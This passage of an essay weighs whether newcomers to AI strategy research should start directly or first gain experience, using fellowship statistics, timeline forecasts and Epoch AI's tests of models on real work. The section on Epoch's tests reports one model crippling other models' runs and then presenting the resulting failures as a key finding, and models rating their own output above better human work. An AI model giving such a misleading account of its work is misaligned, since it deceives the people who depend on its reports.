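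The third argument is that getting experience first may take too long. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview recorded in May that many of the forecasters he most trusted saw about a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. A newcomer who starts following Muehlhauser's advice in December 2026, spending two years in government and two at an AI company, will begin strategy research at the end of 2030. If Clark is right, AI will more likely than not have automated AI research at least two years earlier, and many of the decisions the research was meant to inform may already have been made.

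In 2021, when preparation looked safer, Muehlhauser guessed that a "crunch time", in which people would make the most important decisions about transformative AI, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He also expected policymakers and leading AI companies to make many of those decisions, so a newcomer who is working for one of them then may be more useful than one who is halfway through a report. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for taking a government job as training for research, but leave a reasonable case for taking one to be in government when the decisions are made.

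Todd also argued in the Qureshi interview that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest AI timeline. He considered three scenarios, ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, and so has more to gain from waiting. Todd said that people without a background in AI can move into the field within a couple of months, but he was talking about operations, communications and policy jobs, not strategy research.

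Waiting might also make the questions easier. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that researchers will later have AI tools that can help with the hardest reasoning, and better evidence about AI. If so, a newcomer loses little by spending the next few years on something else. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody knows which risks will become urgent first, and that it would be unwise to count on AI soon doing macrostrategy research well. It wants some people to look ahead now, but most could still do something else.

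### Starting inside a research group

Some newcomers may be able to get guidance while doing strategy research. 80,000 Hours thinks working independently is usually not the most effective way to do macrostrategy research, because independent researchers get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions. One researcher at Forethought, a small organisation that studies how to handle the transition to very advanced AI, also thinks working alone is really hard for most people.

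Forethought hires both people who already have a research direction and people who are still developing one. In its job advert, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, it asks senior fellows to lead their own direction. Research fellows collaborate with and support other staff while they develop theirs, and Forethought expects them to spend 20% to 50% of their time exploring their own ideas. It is also open to visiting researchers for 3 to 12 months. Forethought's staff also offer to mentor people through MATS, a research training programme, and describe themselves on its website as generalists from many different backgrounds.

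Forethought's staff get feedback much more often than a newcomer working alone could expect. In a reply to *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe*, a staff member describes detailed weekly feedback from managers and weekly comments on drafts. Colleagues can notice a weak argument or a question that isn't worth answering. But they may share mistaken assumptions that someone from a ministry or an AI company might be more likely to notice.

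A job like this still carries some of the risk. A Forethought researcher warns that people there don't learn well-scoped skills by default, the way they would in a doctorate or a junior software engineering job, although they have time to study on their own. Someone who finds after a year that strategy research doesn't suit them may therefore have less to offer their next employer than if they had spent the year in government.

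## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

The argument for starting directly assumes that some newcomers will make progress, find a job or a mentor, and have enough time to be useful before AI can do the research itself. Fellowship records and tests of AI models provide some evidence about these assumptions, though hardly anyone collected them for that purpose.

### Do newcomers who try make progress?

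Karnofsky's 2022 list came with instructions for trying the work, so its readers are an obvious group to look at. Caleb Parikh's comment under the post (as calebp) suggests that few of them made a substantial effort. But this is one well-connected person's impression, and it concerns how many people tried, not how many succeeded. People who try briefly and give up also have little reason to report it.

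Evan R. Murphy's two posts on interpretability show that someone can get from the list to a finished argument in about two months. But Murphy didn't say how much experience they started with, so Murphy may not have been a newcomer.

There are better records for fellowships. From 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran a two-year programme that paid people to find and pursue their own research questions. It asked for aptitude but did not ask for significant research experience, according to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*. Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three took research posts, one continued to co-lead FHI's biotechnology team, and one became the programme's project manager. Another received $200,000 to run a research institute, and two went on to study for degrees.

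These results are weak evidence about newcomers, though most people would be pleased with them. The programme had chosen its scholars from a large pool, and at least one had already led the research wing of an effective altruist organisation. Several of the scholars' next jobs were in other fields, such as biotechnology. These were also first jobs, from which we can learn little about whether anyone made progress on a strategy question.

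The scholars' own comments are more informative. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (rosehadshar, 2020), written by the programme's project manager, includes answers from about 11 of the 19 scholars, several of whom had struggled with the lack of structure. One had expected to cope because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision. But their thesis supervisor had given them the theorem to prove, and a proof was either valid or not. At FHI they could use any method from any discipline, and they often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether their work was going too slowly. These scholars struggled even though they had a salary, colleagues and an office in Oxford, which supports Karnofsky's view that self-direction is what makes the work hard.

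MATS, the research training programme that includes a Forethought stream, reported in a notice for its summer 2026 round that it had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Most of that work is probably technical, since 107 of the 126 people offered places that summer had chosen the experimental research track. There is no separate figure for alumni of the Forethought stream.

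The results of a 2025 alumni survey look better still. Depending on the cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, although the accompanying summary gives a different range, 50% to 80% or more. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. If about 446 people had been fellows by then, roughly 28% replied. If nine in ten of those respondents work in AI safety, the share among all fellows could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the others do, to 97%, if all of them do.

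Success stories alone are even weaker evidence. ERA, which also runs research fellowships, has supported more than 200 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts from twelve of them. We would expect to see twelve satisfied fellows whether almost everyone did well or the other 190 or so got nothing out of it, since any organisation of that size can find twelve people to praise it. To get a success rate, one has to divide the number of successes by the number of people who tried.

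The same problem arises when people start from influential work and look for young authors. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, came with models of when various capabilities would arrive. MATS lists a follow-up to those models among its fellows' publications. This shows that people in a training programme can contribute to well-known work, but nobody would have checked who wrote a forecast that attracted no attention.

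Even a complete count wouldn't show what a fellowship had added, because the people it selects might have done well anyway. In an earlier survey by MATS, one person who had become better connected in AI safety thought the programme had brought this forward by more than six months and made it somewhat better, which is a smaller benefit than making it possible.

A fairer test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly didn't. Of the 30 applicants who chose the Policy & Strategy track for summer 2026 and made it onto a mentor's ranked list, 17 received offers and 13 went on the waiting list. Somebody could ask all 30 in 2029 what they had written and whether informed readers thought it was good. Thirty people are too few for a firm answer, but MATS could pool several rounds. For people working alone, a funder could pay for Karnofsky's four-week trial and record everyone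 who started it, including those who quit within days.

### Jobs and mentors

The evidence about jobs is firmer, and it is discouraging. 80,000 Hours says that very few organisations do dedicated macrostrategy research, and that they tend to have very small teams and are very selective. It lists eleven organisations where someone might do such work, but only Forethought appears as a clear example of one focused on AI macrostrategy. Redwood Research mainly works on controlling and aligning AI systems. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) are grantmakers, and a new AI strategy team at Rethink Priorities had yet to publish anything. Two institutes that used to do this research, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed.

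Fellowships are easier to find than jobs, but most applicants don't get one. The FHI figures come from rosehadshar, and the MATS figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI research scholars, first intake | about 150 | 9 | 6% |
| FHI research scholars, second intake | about 250 | 10 | 4% |
| FHI summer fellowship | about 300 | 27 | 9% |
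| MATS, summer 2026, all tracks | 2,203 | 126 | 6% |
| MATS, summer 2026, applicants who chose Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 4% |

The FHI figures cover people who started, excluding a few who turned down an offer, while the MATS figures cover offers. MATS applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 17 may have received offers for technical or governance projects, and there were probably fewer than 17 places for strategy research. Still, 445 people expressed an interest in policy and strategy in a single round, in a field where only dozens do dedicated macrostrategy research.

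These percentages aren't any particular person's chances, because applying takes little effort and nobody knows how many of the 445 could have done the work. At FHI, at least, applicants didn't need connections. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who directed the scholars programme, recalled that just under half of the people it accepted were strangers to everyone on the selection committee. Rosehadshar told one reader about two avoidable mistakes among rejected applicants: describing the value of their research too narrowly, and sounding too sure that nothing would go wrong with it.

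MATS now relies on AI for much of its early selection. In summer 2026, a language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against set criteria. The scoring cut the number of applicants from 1,991 to 804. Mentors reviewed only the remaining applicants. An unusual application from someone with no track record could therefore be rejected before any strategy researcher had read it.

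Each fellow in the Forethought stream meets a mentor once a week, and people working alone mostly lack that kind of guidance. MATS's *Forethought* asks for clear writing, good judgement about which directions matter, and some independence, and treats research experience as a bonus. In their short biographies, only one of the three mentors, Tom Davidson, lists a government job, and none lists a job at a leading AI company. Three people are a very small sample, but they show that it is possible to become a mentor in this field without following Muehlhauser's advice to work in government or at a leading AI company. All three had held research jobs elsewhere before joining Forethought.

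Mentors in the wider track also help with choosing a question, the step that newcomers find hardest. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes projects that should end in something concrete, such as a forecast, a scenario or a policy memo. One mentor picks a broad area with the fellow and then helps turn it into a "sharp and well-defined" project. This help makes the fellow much more likely to finish something in ten weeks, but it also makes the result weaker evidence that the fellow could choose the next question alone.

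The number of places is growing, since MATS moved in 2026 to three fellowships a year. The January 2027 round lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, but applications closed on 6 September. Anyone who decides to try in December 2026 must wait for a later round, which leaves time for a small project of the kind 80,000 Hours recommends. Newcomers can currently see that jobs are scarce, but not how many go to people with no track record in strategy research. It would help them a great deal if employers published that figure for their recent hires.

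### How long there is to prepare

Forecasters disagree about this by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI better than any human expert, at about 20%.

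Suppose a newcomer could start in January 2027, and that human strategy research stops being useful once AI matches experts in every field. Taking the end of 2030 for Patel's forecast and the end of 2040 for Erdil's, the newcomer would have this many years in which to do research:

| Plan | If AI takes over at the end of 2030 | If AI takes over at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 4 | 14 |
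| Prepare for two years first | 2 | 12 |
| Prepare for four years first | 0 | 10 |

On the later date, four years of preparation are worthwhile if they make the person at least 40% more useful in each remaining year. A gain that large seems quite plausible for someone who spends the four years in government or at an AI company. Two years of preparation need to make the person only about 17% more useful. On the earlier date, two years of preparation have to double the person's usefulness, and four years leave no time for research.

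Few people should be certain of either date. Someone who gives the earlier date a 20% chance and the later one 80% can expect 12 years of research by starting now, or eight after four years of preparation. To break even, the preparation has to make each year of research 50% more productive. At even odds, the figure is 80%. Long preparation is therefore defensible for someone who thinks Patel is probably wrong, but hard to defend if they think he is probably right.

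This arithmetic leaves out two things. People who start now also improve with practice, so preparation has to help more to justify the delay. But if the last few years before the transition matter much more than the earlier ones, being at one's best then may be more useful than having produced more reports by 2028.

The measurements don't show which forecast is right, but they make Patel's easier to believe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software, and their length is how long they take a skilled person. The length AI could complete half the time was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

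Finding new ideas seems to be harder for the models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. These are early results from a comparison with a single technique, so they can't rule out Patel's timeline of a couple of years. If models start matching several human discoveries of this kind, a newcomer should probably abandon a four-year plan. Earlier in the year, Patel himself would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, so it makes sense to choose a plan that one can revise.

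### Does AI help beginners or replace them?

80,000 Hours thinks AI tools might help researchers, but it isn't counting on them to take over soon because it sees AI development as "jagged", meaning that models can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar.

The research group Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI models can do, some of which resembles strategy research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

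In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The two models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

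Epoch published another round in November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's stayed the same. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

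These weaknesses matter a lot for strategy research, where much of the job is deciding what is worth asking and which considerations could change the answer. But the study is small, and Epoch's staff had some stake in whether a machine could replace them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports a counter-example in which the academic Ethan Mollick asked the model for original academic research and got something interesting and useful. Mollick was looking for impressive demonstrations, however, so we can't tell how often the model would manage it.

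Epoch tested whether AI could replace a competent employee working alone, not whether it would help a beginner. A newcomer can use a model to explain a technical paper, write code for a forecast or suggest objections to a draft. Matthewp's worry that learning enough about AI would take much longer than a year may carry less weight now that a model can answer questions at any time. But a beginner may not notice when the model is wrong. An experienced researcher would probably have wondered why 22% of the runs came back empty, while a beginner might have written up the finding. A model that rates its own output above better human work is also a poor substitute for a mentor in judging a newcomer's draft.

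AI may also replace beginners before it replaces the field as a whole. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Small, clearly defined jobs like this are the easiest for a senior researcher to hand to a new assistant. If AI takes over these jobs, newcomers will have fewer ways to be useful while they learn, and will have to show good judgement sooner.

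An experiment could test whether AI models help newcomers do strategy research or replace them. Researchers would give a few dozen newcomers the same strategy question and a week to work on it, half with AI models and half without. They would also have a model answer the question alone. Experienced strategy researchers would then grade the answers without knowing who or what had written them. If the newcomers with AI did better than those without, the models helped. If the model alone did just as well as the newcomers using it, the newcomers were adding little.
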